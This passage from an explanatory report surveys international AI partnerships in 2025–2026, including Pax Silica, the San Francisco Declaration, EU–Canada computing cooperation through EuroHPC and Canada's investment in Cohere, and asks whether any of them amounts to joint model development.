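The broadest is Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, which began in December 2025. Its founding declaration encourages members to work together on a long list of technologies, including "frontier foundation models", but sets up no programme, budget or common body to build one. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by June 2026, and that critics call it unfocused and non-binding.

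The Pax Silica partnership's practical projects are modest. NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* reports that the United States committed $50 million to a system for speeding trusted shipments through Panama. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads the partnership, described it as "not another international bureaucracy". A common developer would need permanent staff, a budget and voting rules, which is roughly what Helberg wants to avoid.

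On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. In the text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, they agree to protect sensitive technology, including software and knowledge that would give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage. They also agree to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy supplies and data networks, and plan working groups on policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and security.

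The declaration doesn't provide for joint model development. A model's weights would probably count as sensitive technology, so members might cooperate to prevent their theft, but each country's companies would still own them. The declaration also doesn't separate civil from military AI, because it treats economic security as part of national security. A News relayed a report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign a week later.

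In September, the leaders of 22 other governments, including those of Canada, Germany and Australia, called for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new UN institution. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The proposed institution would set standards and help verify them, but the leaders did not call for it to build models.

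The EU and Canada have come closest to joint development. In December 2025 they agreed to "explore" fundamental research on new kinds of AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). Canada made a similar agreement with Germany two months later. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) names the work of LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety research organisation, as a possible area for cooperation.

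At a summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026, EU and Canadian leaders said they intended to cooperate more on computing capacity, data and AI models, according to News' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future* (2026). WAM's *EU, Canada launch strategic alliance covering AI, critical minerals, Ukraine support* (2026) describes an AI partnership "aimed at developing safe AI systems". The partnership could eventually include a common model, but neither report mentions one.

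Canada and European governments have definitely pooled computing. Canada became the 39th state in EuroHPC, which has a budget of 8.2 billion euros and through which European governments buy supercomputers together. Canadian laboratories and companies can now apply for time on machines such as Jupiter, in Germany, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Each user trains its own model and keeps it. The EU also hopes to raise 30 billion euros, largely from private investors, for seven much larger AI data centres that would be open to users from every participating state. Leicht told Politico that Europe and Canada still depend on the United States, where companies are building far bigger clusters.

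States may first develop AI jointly through a company. The day before the Montreal announcement, Canada said it would invest 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in the Toronto AI developer Cohere, which is effectively taking over Germany's Aleph Alpha. Prime Minister Mark Carney called the partnership an example of what Europe and Canada could do together, according to The Standard's *From minerals to AI, EU and Canada to forge new alliance* (2026). Canada's investment is closer to Bostrom's plan for investment in private developers than to a civil pool. If other governments bought shares too, they would still have to negotiate whether Cohere could sell the resulting models to Canada's armed forces.
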